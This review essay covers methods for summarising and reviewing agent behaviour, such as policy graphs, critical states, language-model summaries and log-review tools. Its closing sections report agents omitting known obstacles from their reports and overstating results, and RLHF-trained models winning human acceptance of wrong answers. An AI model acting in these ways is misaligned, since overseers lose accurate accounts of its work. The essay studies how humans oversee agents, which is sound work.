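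For the same reason, simulated users are a weak guide to how much feedback real people need. The AI Teacher did better than three other ways of choosing examples when simulated users learned exactly as it assumed, and it still taught them effectively when they didn't. With 24 real people, the differences in how well they could predict the robots were not significant.

People also bring expectations that a simulation may leave out. The AI Teacher's recycling robot had about 80,000 states, but many participants found its behaviour intuitive and learned it quickly. The navigation robot had only 400 states, yet some participants found it the hardest of the three. Qian and Unhelkar think this was because it did unexpected things, such as driving backwards. A simulated user that starts with equal belief in every candidate lacks the expectations that would make this behaviour surprising. Designers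 can use simulated users to find mistakes in a system and discard weak versions, but they need real people to find out how many examples or questions are enough.

### Reusing people's work

Some human input remains useful when the user or the agent changes. A predicate such as "behind" describes the road rather than the car's policy, so it works for every user and for later versions of the agent. Users can also save a query and rerun it on recordings of a new version.

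Answers from earlier users can give a system a better starting point. PPS begins by treating every candidate as equally likely, so with 32 candidates it starts with 5 bits of uncertainty. If half of earlier users had held the same belief, PPS could start by giving that belief a probability of 50%, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 3.5 bits. Narayan's collection of common misconceptions could supply such figures. But new users would have to resemble the earlier ones, and records from university students may not suit firefighters.

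A person's earlier answers can help after a policy update. In the PPS trial, participants saw three examples of the new policy before they answered any questions about it, so the program could personalise those examples only by using their answers about the old policy.

Clips of an old version are much less reusable, since an update can make an agent worse in situations where it used to do well. Solomon and colleagues measured how often people caught a harmful update. At those rates, if each catch were independent, someone facing three harmful updates would catch all three 38% of the time with the high-contrast board and 7% of the time with the same board. An agent that changes often therefore needs repeated checks, and viewing time grows with the number of versions. In that study, five rounds of corrections and checks, together with the tutorial and final questions, took a median of about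 25 minutes.

### Have researchers varied the amount?

The most direct way to find out how much feedback is enough would be to give people different amounts of the same kind and test what they learned. A limited search found no study that did this for behaviour summaries.

Some experiments come close to testing how much feedback is enough. Lee and colleagues compared tailored teaching with watching alone and found that the kind of interaction matters even when the number of interactions stays the same, but their comparison doesn't show whether half as many demonstrations and tests would have been enough. Sequeira and Gervasio's summaries contained one, four or six clips, but the clips also differed in kind. Huang and colleagues found almost no link between the number of clips and people's scores, but their participants only watched and gave no feedback.

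Comparing people who chose their own amount of feedback can be misleading. The four ASQ-IT users who found the exact trigger in the third task made 7.5 queries on average and watched 39 clips, while the other four made 5.3 queries and watched 21. Perhaps the extra effort helped, or perhaps more motivated people tried harder and reasoned better. Tailored teaching creates the opposite bias because people who make mistakes get more tests, so a simple comparison could make tests appear to harm understanding.

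A better experiment would assign people at random to answer 0, 6, 12 or 24 questions and let them spend the rest of a fixed session watching clips. It would show designers when another question stops being worth the time.

### What the amount depends on

Until someone runs such an experiment, designers can judge how much is enough by what the user needs to do. Five clips were often enough for people to tell which of two Pac-Man agents was better. Someone working alongside a robot needs to predict its actions, and the number of examples this takes depends on how much the robot's behaviour differs from what they expect.

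The calculation for rare faults also shows how much a quiz can prove about a user. If a user correctly predicts the agent's action in 12 out of 12 random situations, we can be 95% confident only that they would be right at least 78% of the time. To show at least 90% accuracy with the same confidence, they would need 29 correct answers in a row. A designer could keep testing until users reach the standard the job requires, instead of fixing the number of questions in advance. Quick learners would then finish sooner, but users who make mistakes would need more than 29 questions to meet the 90% standard.

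How much feedback is enough depends most on the consequences of a mistake. A fault that occurs in one game in 100 may be acceptable in a Pac-Man agent. If a driving agent has a dangerous fault that occurs once in 10,000 journeys, a person would have to watch about 30,000 random journeys for a 95% chance of seeing it. Anyone approving such an agent therefore has to rely on selection, queries or deliberate tests to find the fault.

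## Can the methods cope with long tasks, many agents and language-model agents?

A five-clip summary suits an agent in a small maze. A larger task has more kinds of situations to show, its clips have to be longer to make sense, and viewers may have to follow several agents at once.

Every extra feature multiplies the number of possible situations, so a summary of fixed size covers a shrinking share of them. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. Long tasks also need longer clips, because causes and effects are further apart. A Pac-Man clip of 40 states can show a whole escape from a ghost. In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, the trained agent that Admoni and colleagues tested played for 235 steps on average. A clip of an agent making a pickaxe explains little if the agent gathered the wood long before. For a team of nine robots, showing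 each one separately takes nine times as much video as showing one, and the viewer still has to work out which of the 36 pairs are cooperating.

Agents built on language models produce far longer records. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an agent that had to research and write a machine-learning paper. It passed parts of the work to other agents, called sub-agents, 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 650 hours.

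### A policy as a graph

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) shows the policy as a graph instead of clips. Each node stands for a group of similar states, and the arrows show what the agent does there and where it is likely to end up. McCalmon and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and Liu, McCalmon and colleagues published a longer version in 2023, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*.

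One of their examples is Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley but can't build up enough speed by driving straight at the hill. CAPS summarises the agent in five steps:

1. The user writes short descriptions of possible situations. Mountain Car has ten, five for position (such as "at the bottom") and five for movement (such as "moving left slowly").
2. The program records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.
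3. It groups similar steps with a decision tree, which learns to separate the recorded data from artificial data spread evenly over the same range. Cutting the tree off higher up gives fewer, larger groups.
4. It draws arrows between the groups and estimates the probability of each move from the recordings.
5. It labels each group with the descriptions that are true of most of its states.

The user can choose the size of the graph or let the program pick the one that minimises

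value error + average uncertainty about the action + λ × number of groups

The value error is the gap between the values the graph implies and the agent's own estimates. The uncertainty is zero if the agent always does the same thing within each group. Suppose λ is 0.02 and the first two terms add up to 0.5 with 4 groups, 0.2 with 10 and 0.1 with 30. Adding λ times the number of groups gives totals of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.70, so the program picks 10 groups, which has the lowest total.

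An earlier method used a description only if it was true of every state in a group, which could leave a group with no label. In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, CAPS labelled one such group as having the pole upright and the cart on the left or in the middle, moving left or right. This label is accurate but not very informative. Labelling by majority can also hide unusual states in otherwise ordinary groups.

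Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on 163 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw a still image from Mountain Car and picked the matching node. They then learned the right answer and predicted the agent's next action. A separate group had no graph and only predicted the action.

| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
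| Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, which doesn't match these results.)

Almost nobody predicted the action without a graph, probably because the car has to reverse up the left slope to gain momentum. The CAPS graph was clearly the easiest to use. But once people knew the right node, they could read the action off its arrows, so the study doesn't show that they understood the policy well enough to predict the action without the graph. Only the CAPS graph had labels in words, which may account for much of its advantage. Mountain Car has just two features, position and speed, so the study is weak evidence about larger tasks.

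In a second study, which had no comparison group, students could ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. Of the 44 who completed the Mountain Car part, 48% became more confident that they understood the agent and 18% became less confident.

### Teams without a central controller

Graphs like these grow quickly when there are several agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) adapted CAPS to teams by drawing one graph per agent. The graphs for nine rescue robots with seven tasks had 534 nodes in total.

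Their own method shows only which robots did each task and in what order. Each robot follows its own policy and sees only what is near it, and the team has no shared clock, so it is often impossible to tell from the recordings which of two robots finished its task first. The method therefore uses a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow from one task to another only if the first must have come earlier.

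Suppose three robots record these sequences:

- **Robot 1**: clear debris, rescue victim
- **Robot 2**: put out fire, rescue victim, deliver supplies
- **Robot 3**: clear debris, deliver supplies

Robots that share a task finish it together. The diagram has arrows from the debris to the victim, from the fire to the victim, and from the victim to the supplies. Robot 3 also cleared the debris before it delivered the supplies, but the program leaves out an arrow from the debris to the supplies because the other arrows already imply it. There is no arrow between the debris and the fire because either could have come first.

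For the nine robots, the diagrams had 8 nodes, compared with 534 in the larger graphs. This comparison favours the new method because each diagram covers one run, while the larger graphs cover 100. All 100 runs in this setting produced different diagrams, although grouping them by number of arrows gave six types. A summary of the three most frequent plans would therefore have described only three of the runs.

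Twenty people compared the new summaries with separate graphs for each robot. The new summaries presented the three most frequent plans as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules. For each method, participants answered six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task always came before another. They answered 4.25 questions correctly on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference, and took about as long with both. Boggess and colleagues point out that separate graphs can mislead, because each robot's most likely sequence may not belong to the team's most likely plan. Participants hardly noticed the improvement, rating the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness.

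Users can also ask when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it, or what happens afterwards. The answers distinguish between tasks that must come first and tasks that may have to. In a second study, 21 people made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with an older method. The questions in that study involved small teams, such as four robots with four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain, so an operator could do very little with it even if it was correct.

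### A policy as text

SySLLM, built by Admoni and colleagues, shortens recordings of an agent by turning them into prose. For each step, a program writes one sentence about what the agent can see and another about what it does, such as "move forward". A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) then summarises the agent's behaviour from these captions, the rewards and a description of the task. The summaries covered 50 runs of each agent in small grid worlds and five in Crafter.

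When the captions are too long for the model to read at once, the program splits them into parts. The model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. This can handle recordings of any length, but a rare event reaches the final text only if every round of summarising keeps it. If each round has a 70% chance of keeping the event, the chance that it is still there is 49% after two rounds and 34% after three. The model also writes several versions of the summary, and the program picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. This reduces the effect of a single odd version, but if only one version mentions a real fault, the program may well discard that version.

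To check for invented claims, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half credit for partial matches. On average, the language model's summaries covered 84% of the students' claims, and the students accepted 84% of the model's. For example, every student rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares.

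Admoni and colleagues describe this as minimal hallucination, but the remaining 16% could matter to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent. The experts were also an imperfect standard, because they had seen two minutes of behaviour while the model had read dozens of runs. They could have rejected a true claim or missed that the summary left out something rare.

The user study compared text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos for three agents that had to unlock a door. One headed for its goal efficiently, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192, of whom 75.5% preferred the text. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary. People who read the text were significantly more confident about the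 short-sighted agent.

One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at apparently random corners. But the language model has no access to the agent's internal calculations, so it infers reasons from the captions, much as a person might from a video. A written summary saves viewers from having to interpret the behaviour themselves, but it also makes wrong interpretations harder to notice.

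### Follow-up questions in ordinary language

A reader may want to know more about one point in a summary. Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent, which answers typed questions about a water-tank controller, can test alternatives the user suggests. For example, a user might ask why the agent doesn't use a simple on-off controller. The system makes up to ten attempts to write code for that controller, with one language model suggesting corrections after each failure. It then runs the new controller for the chosen period, returns control to the agent, and compares the results.

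In one example, the water in a tank moved away from its target level before moving towards it. In simulation, having the agent do the opposite corrected this problem in one tank but worsened it in another, so the agent's apparent mistake was a reasonable compromise.

The system chose tools with high accuracy in a test of 90 questions that Kim and colleagues produced themselves, though accuracy fell to 85% with the smallest model and no worked examples. Many of the errors involved requests that more than one tool could have handled. The researchers used examples to judge the quality of the explanations, but did not test whether these helped people understand the agent.

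### Reviewing a language-model agent's work

A language model can be the policy. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes such agents in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is roughly the text in the model's context, an action might be a command or a web search, and the trajectory is a written log.

People already review these logs selectively. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use such agents. One had runs of 5 to 30 minutes and spent 30 minutes to an hour making sense of each. Two others had runs that could last 19 hours or more and spent more than two hours. Of 14 researchers in a later study, 13 said they skimmed for whatever looked important, 12 asked the agent follow-up questions, and only two read everything in order.

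People who skim can miss small decisions with large effects. One interviewee discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. The 12 developers interviewed by Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, doubted the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred a record of what the agent had actually done.

Two studies measured how quickly and accurately people could find things in such records. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which displays a programming agent's run as a branching diagram with errors in red. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display with timelines and colour-coded activity. In both studies, each participant used the new display and an existing one.

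| Display | People | Seconds per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | 44 | 95% |
| Ordinary log | 20 | 100 | 76% |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 90 | 93% |
| Existing dashboard | 8 | 145 | 80% |

All these differences were statistically significant, though AgentGUI's gain in accuracy is partly due to one person who scored only 50% with the existing dashboard. The results show that layout alone can save a reviewer a lot of time. But in both studies the researchers supplied the questions, and Zhao and colleagues also told people where to find the relevant information. Someone reviewing a real run has to decide what to look for, and neither study measured how long reviewing a whole run takes.

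Atlas, which Suh and colleagues built, helps with that decision by showing the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. Fourteen people reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and document viewer. Both displays contained the rejected options, but they were harder to find in the chat's text. The median rating for how well people could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

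These are people's own impressions, which earlier studies of behaviour summaries found to be a poor guide to understanding. The one concrete success came in a week-long trial with six people. One user had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had worked, and the tree showed that this conclusion was wrong. The tree may still miss choices that the agent never recorded as choices, such as the sample of 20.

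### Searching and labelling long records

Other tools search the record for the reviewer. *Graphectory Viewer (2026)* describes a test in which five people looked through sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. This task is close to an ASQ-IT query. Some patterns, such as repeated commands, are easy to define exactly, so a computer can count them without human judgment.

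It is harder to find the point where an agent stopped investigating and started writing up. Transect, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses language models for such judgments. Evaluators first define categories of behaviour, with help from experts where necessary. The program then extracts recorded facts, such as token use and messages from people, and has one or more models divide the run into labelled phases. It shows everything on one timeline and links each label to the original text.

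The timeline of the paper-writing run showed that the agent spent most of its effort on practical operations and producing the manuscript, and did little sustained work on forming hypotheses. A short excerpt could not have shown this. CAPS similarly compresses behaviour by replacing many detailed states with a few labelled groups.

The labels can be wrong even when several models agree on them, as Pilditch and colleagues warn, so people still have to check them against the text. Transect labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. This is a serious limitation in a run where sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens. Evaluators could estimate the error rate by reading a random sample of the labelled passages, which would take far less time than reading the whole run.

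### Finding important moments without Q-values

Most language-model agents don't estimate a Q-value for each possible action, so HIGHLIGHTS can't be applied to them directly. CAPS, like *IxDRL*, can instead identify important states by how strongly the agent favours particular actions, but a strong preference doesn't mean that the choice matters. Language models also assign probabilities to the next token rather than to whole actions, so a model may split its probability between "delete" and "remove" even though both words lead to the same action.

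Error messages are another imperfect substitute. One VibeTrace user saw three errors in a run that was supposed to produce a web page. The first, a web search that hit a usage limit, did no harm because later searches worked. The other two both happened because nobody had given the agent permission to write files. A summary that ranked moments by errors would have given all three equal weight and might have left out the missing permission.

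A more direct measure would be to return to a step, make the agent try different actions, and compare how often it succeeds:

importance = highest success rate − lowest success rate

If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs after testing its code and 30% after skipping the test, the importance of that choice is 0.5. This keeps the original idea of the score without needing Q-values, but it requires many runs. Trying three actions ten times each at 50 steps takes 1,500 partial runs, and a success rate near 50% estimated from ten tries is typically off by about 16 percentage points. The method also works only if the program can undo everything the agent has done since that step, which is impossible if, for example, the agent has sent a real email.

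Developers can already make such comparisons by hand. *AgentStepper (2026)* describes a tool that pauses a programming agent and lets the user change its next command or the result it receives. Connecting the tool to each of three existing agents took about 40 lines of code. Like the AI Teacher's custom situations, the tool is limited because users have to think of something worth changing.

VibeTrace lets users return to an earlier step and correct the agent, and can turn the correction into an instruction for later tasks. After one user complained that an agent had chosen a website's colours without asking, the system wrote a rule to settle the visual style before building anything. In a test with simulated feedback, an agent with such rules succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts at programming tasks, compared with 65 for an agent without them. Results varied by about as much between repeated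 tests. The rules also reduced costs by 15.5%.

### One run or a general pattern

Methods that model the user's beliefs are harder to transfer. PPS needed a list of 24 or 32 policies that a user might have in mind, and nobody could write a comparable list for an agent that accepts almost any request. A narrower list might work for a single question, such as whether the agent asks before deleting files, but the reviewing tools described here leave users to decide what they need to know.

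Most of these tools also explain what an agent did in one run, whereas a behaviour summary should convey the whole policy.

Evaluators need many runs over varied tasks to learn how an agent behaves in general, but Pilditch and colleagues note that evaluators can do only a few repetitions when each run is long.

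## When can people trust a summary to reveal an agent's faults?

Trusting a summary of a driving agent means expecting the summary to show a serious fault if the agent has one. This is different from trusting the agent to drive well. A poor set of clips may make a terrible driver look safe when a good set might have revealed its faults.

How far a reassuring summary should raise someone's trust in the agent depends on how far they can trust the summary. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has a dangerous fault, then watches a summary and sees nothing wrong. If the summary would reveal such a fault with probability d, the chance that the agent has one is now

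0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

The chance falls to 2.4% if d is 0.9, but only to 15% if d is 0.3, although the clips may look equally reassuring in both cases.

The value of d can easily be low because the fault has to occur in the recordings, the program has to select it, and the viewer has to recognise it. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 70%, d is only about 0.3.

### Critical states

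Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tried to help people rely on an agent only where it deserves it. (Sandy Huang also led the 2017 study of how a simulated car can communicate its objectives.) Their method shows people how the agent acts in its critical states, where a few actions are much better than the rest. A state s is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t

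where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the worst Q-value instead of the average, so one terrible action is enough to make a state look important. In this invented example, a car has ten possible actions:

| Situation | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 for nine actions, −100 for one | 110 | 11 |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 10 for one action, −100 for nine | 110 | 99 |

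HIGHLIGHTS ranks the two situations equally. With a threshold of 50, only the second is critical.

For agents without Q-values, Huang and colleagues instead define a state as critical if the agent nearly always takes the same action there. This definition works only with suitable training, because many trained agents always take the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards random behaviour, so that their agents learned to vary their actions where the choice hardly mattered. Even then, they found the definition based on Q-values more reliable.

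The viewer compares the agent's critical states with their own idea of what is critical. They may find three kinds of mistake:

- **A missing state**: the car doesn't treat a red light as critical.
- **A false alarm**: the car treats slowing down as critical when the vehicle in front is far away.
- **A wrong action**: the car recognises a critical state but does the wrong thing.

Suppose a car's critical states are red lights, pedestrians on a crossing and empty crossings. One viewer might refuse to use the car because it stops at empty crossings. Another might accept it but prepare to take over if a pedestrian steps into the road elsewhere, because that is not one of its critical states.

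Huang and colleagues first tested whether people notice such mistakes, using the game Pong and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand, with at most one mistake in each set. The sixth learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. Seeing a wrong action significantly lowered people's trust in the agent and their willingness to use it. Missing states and false alarms did not significantly lower either, though weak evidence suggested that they made people more willing to take control (p = 0.11). People also intervened too much. Almost half of those who saw a set with no mistakes would still have taken over in a critical state like one they had seen the agent handle correctly.

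The main study tested whether people came to rely on the better of two driving agents. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less-trained agent failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. The 60 participants judged both agents after seeing ten critical states for each, a one-minute drive by each, or each agent's actions in random states. To avoid showing ten versions of the same event, the program sorted each agent's most critical states into ten groups by similarity and showed the most critical one from each.

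Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in several new situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. People who had seen critical states also gave the better agent higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

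Critical states helped people rely more on the better agent, at least in what they said they would do. But this result combines all seven situations, so it doesn't show that people would have taken over when the worse agent was about to fail. People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either agent, and some of their extra reliance on the worse agent may have been a mistake.

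### Deciding when to take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed summaries specifically for people who have to decide when to stop an agent. In their formal model, a person watches the agent and can take over at any step. They then control it for a fixed number of steps, h, at a cost c. Taking over is worthwhile if

expected reward if the person takes over − expected reward if the agent continues > c

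If the agent can expect 4 points, the person can expect 10, and c is 3, the person should take over. If the person can expect only 6, they should let the agent continue, even though they would score slightly higher than the agent.

This changes which faults a summary needs to show. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that keeps changing lanes for no reason on an empty road, but the passenger has no need to intervene.

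Their selection methods don't need the agent's Q-values. The program records many runs, sets some aside, and scores each possible summary by how much a separate model can learn from it. In the version they tested with people, the model learns only from the states and actions in the summary, then predicts the agent's actions in the runs set aside. The summary's score is the average log probability the model gave to the agent's actual actions.

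Suppose a model trained on one summary gives the agent's real actions in three states probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, for a score of −0.88. A model trained on another summary gives each real action 60%, for a score of −0.51. The second summary scores higher because the first model gave wrong actions a total probability of 90% in the third state.

There are too many possible summaries to score them all, so the program uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of runs, keeps some of the best, and makes new sets by combining runs from two good ones. It also adds some completely new sets in each round.

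Menkes and colleagues gave a simulated car a deliberate fault. The car drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. They showed 160 people a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. Participants then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on the five questions that had a right answer (p = 0.02).

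This shows that the score measures something useful to people. The study compared only high-scoring summaries with low-scoring ones, so it doesn't show that the method is better than HIGHLIGHTS or random clips. Participants also had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so they couldn't intervene too often or too rarely, which is the problem the formal model describes. The tested score ignores c and how well the person drives, and it counts the needless lane changes on an empty road as much as any other behaviour. Menkes and colleagues also proposed a score that favours clips of situations with uncertain outcomes, but left testing it with people to future work.

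### When the agent's own values miss the fault

HIGHLIGHTS and the main version of critical states both use the agent's Q-values to choose what to show, so if a car has not learned that red lights matter, its summary will probably leave them out. The viewer could then detect the fault only by noticing that no clip shows a red light.

The Pong study suggests that people are bad at noticing gaps in a summary, since missing states didn't lower their ratings of the agent. Each group had only about 12 people, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues also suspect that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. But driving involves far more situations to keep in mind than Pong, which should make gaps harder to spot.

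One remedy is to add clips chosen at random, without using the agent's values. If a car runs a red light in a fifth of its journeys, five random journeys have a 67% chance of including at least one example. A few random clips are therefore likely to reveal common faults, but not rare ones. They also give viewers some idea of how the agent normally behaves.

Random clips did worse than selected ones in the experiments with HIGHLIGHTS and critical states, but those experiments didn't test a mixture of the two. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend a similar mixture of frequent and infrequent moments, which helped people judge where some of the Frogger agents needed practice.

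Another remedy is to let a separate model choose the clips, as Menkes and colleagues did. Their model learns what the agent does but not how much the agent values it, so running a red light can affect the score as much as any other action. People have tested this remedy in one study, on a fault that affected a whole lane. It would probably work less well for rare faults. Suppose a fault affects 1% of states and the summary leaves it out, so the model gives the agent's real action there a probability of only 5%. This lowers the average score by about 0.03, which slightly better predictions of ordinary driving could easily outweigh.

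Combining the importance scores of several agents would address the same problem, but Amir and Amir only proposed this. It would also fail if the designer had forgotten to penalise running red lights, because all the agents, and any separate model that estimates values from the same reward, would probably share the fault.

### When the clips leave out what matters

A program can also find the right moment but show too little of it. HIGHLIGHTS clips in the Pac-Man experiments ended ten states after the important one, so viewers would not have seen any consequence that took longer to appear. In the ASQ-IT fault study, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips often saw a crash without its cause. Longer clips would help in both cases, but people's patience is limited. Participants in a pilot study by Menkes and colleagues felt that seven episodes were too many, which is one reason the main study used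 five.

Letting users query for clips is a more precise remedy. A viewer who sees a crash can request other clips that begin the same way, and one who notices that there are no red lights can ask for clips that include them. In the ASQ-IT study, people who could write queries found the exact trigger more often than those who had only HIGHLIGHTS clips. But the study had just 13 participants, and they already knew there was a fault to find.

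Queries still depend on someone thinking of the situations to search for, such as red lights. In the Pong study, Huang and colleagues asked participants which states they considered critical before showing them anything about the agent. Someone checking a real agent could similarly list important situations before searching for clips of each one. This would make them less likely to overlook a gap just because the clips they had watched seemed complete. If a search found no clips of a situation, they would know they had no evidence about it and could stage it in a simulator.

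### When viewers generalise wrongly

Even a summary that shows the fault can mislead people about the agent. In another part of the pilot study, participants saw a summary of one agent and had to pick that agent out of several. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose an agent that they saw colliding, regardless of its speed or how often it changed lanes. They seem to have given the collision more weight than everything else they had seen.

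People can make the opposite mistake and generalise too far from good behaviour. Someone who sees a car stop for a pedestrian on a crossing may expect it to stop for pedestrians everywhere. Others generalise too little, like the Pong participants who wanted to take over in a situation similar to one the agent had already handled well.

Amir and Amir proposed in 2018 that researchers judge summaries by whether people can predict an agent's actions, and several later studies did so. The closed-loop teaching experiment by Lee and colleagues is good evidence that prediction tests, combined with tailored examples, can improve people's understanding of an agent. But the agents in that experiment acted optimally for their goals, so it doesn't show that tests help people find faults.

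An ordinary prediction test could easily miss a fault. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of situations, a viewer who knows nothing about the fault can still predict its actions correctly 99% of the time. The test therefore needs questions about situations where the viewer is likely to be wrong.

The separate model that Menkes and colleagues used to score summaries could help to find situations where a summary misleads people. If the model is trained only on the summary and makes a wrong prediction, a viewer who generalises in a similar way will probably make the same mistake. A designer could turn those situations into quiz questions and add a clip wherever many people answer wrongly. For critical states, Huang and colleagues similarly suggest working out how people generalise from the examples, then showing more states to correct their mistakes. Neither group tested these uses, and a model that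 copies actions may not reveal the mistakes of people who think about an agent's goals.

### When a summary is more convincing than accurate

In her doctoral research statement, *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) warns that fluent explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. She adds that more abstract summaries are harder to judge for faithfulness, meaning how well they match what the agent does. For example, experts rejected 16% of the claims in her own group's summaries. The Pac-Man experiments showed that video can also create false confidence, but viewers at least see the behaviour itself.

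The problem could get worse if a system learns from people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference learning that developers use to train language models. They trained small models on two tasks:

- **Questions**: the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model of people's judgments.
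- **Programming**: the model wrote a program. It earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

People then judged whether each output was correct. Thirty-five people checked the answers to the questions, and they could read the text and had three minutes per answer. Ten students checked the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

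| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and they were also harder to read.

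However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the training. The code had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the texts, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full texts, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

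The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Its results for the human judges are still useful because they don't depend on why the models became persuasive. With the text available, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, whereas they would have accepted half by guessing.

Using viewers' ratings to train a system that writes summaries could also reward it for misleading viewers, because people can rate a misleading display highly, as they did in Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates.

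Researchers can try to measure whether an explanation is faithful, rather than whether it sounds right. Admoni does this for language models that explain their own decisions. Her method estimates how much each part of the input influenced the decision and how much it influenced the explanation, then compares the two. If the decision depended mostly on one fact and the explanation emphasises another, the explanation scores badly. She found that this score was largely unrelated to how often a model was right, and that training could improve it without making the model less accurate. A summary of a separate agent needs a different check, which compares the summary's claims with recordings of what the agent did.

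### Agents that report on their own work

Agents built on language models often write a report summarising their own behaviour when they finish a task, and a busy user may read nothing else.

These reports can leave out problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the company's new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's safety report on the models, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had detected them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) says OpenAI had already abandoned the October release of another model, partly because it sometimes did not accurately report what it had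 or had not done.

Reports can also make results look better than they are. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes a study in which agents had six days to research questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. The agents had AI tools review their drafts. They gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The human reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because of unsupported conclusions. Cautious wording doesn't necessarily make a report easy to check either. One reviewer complained that the writing was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

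Finding out what an agent really did can take a long time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) reports that its researchers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Most users couldn't do this for every task, but they could check a sample.

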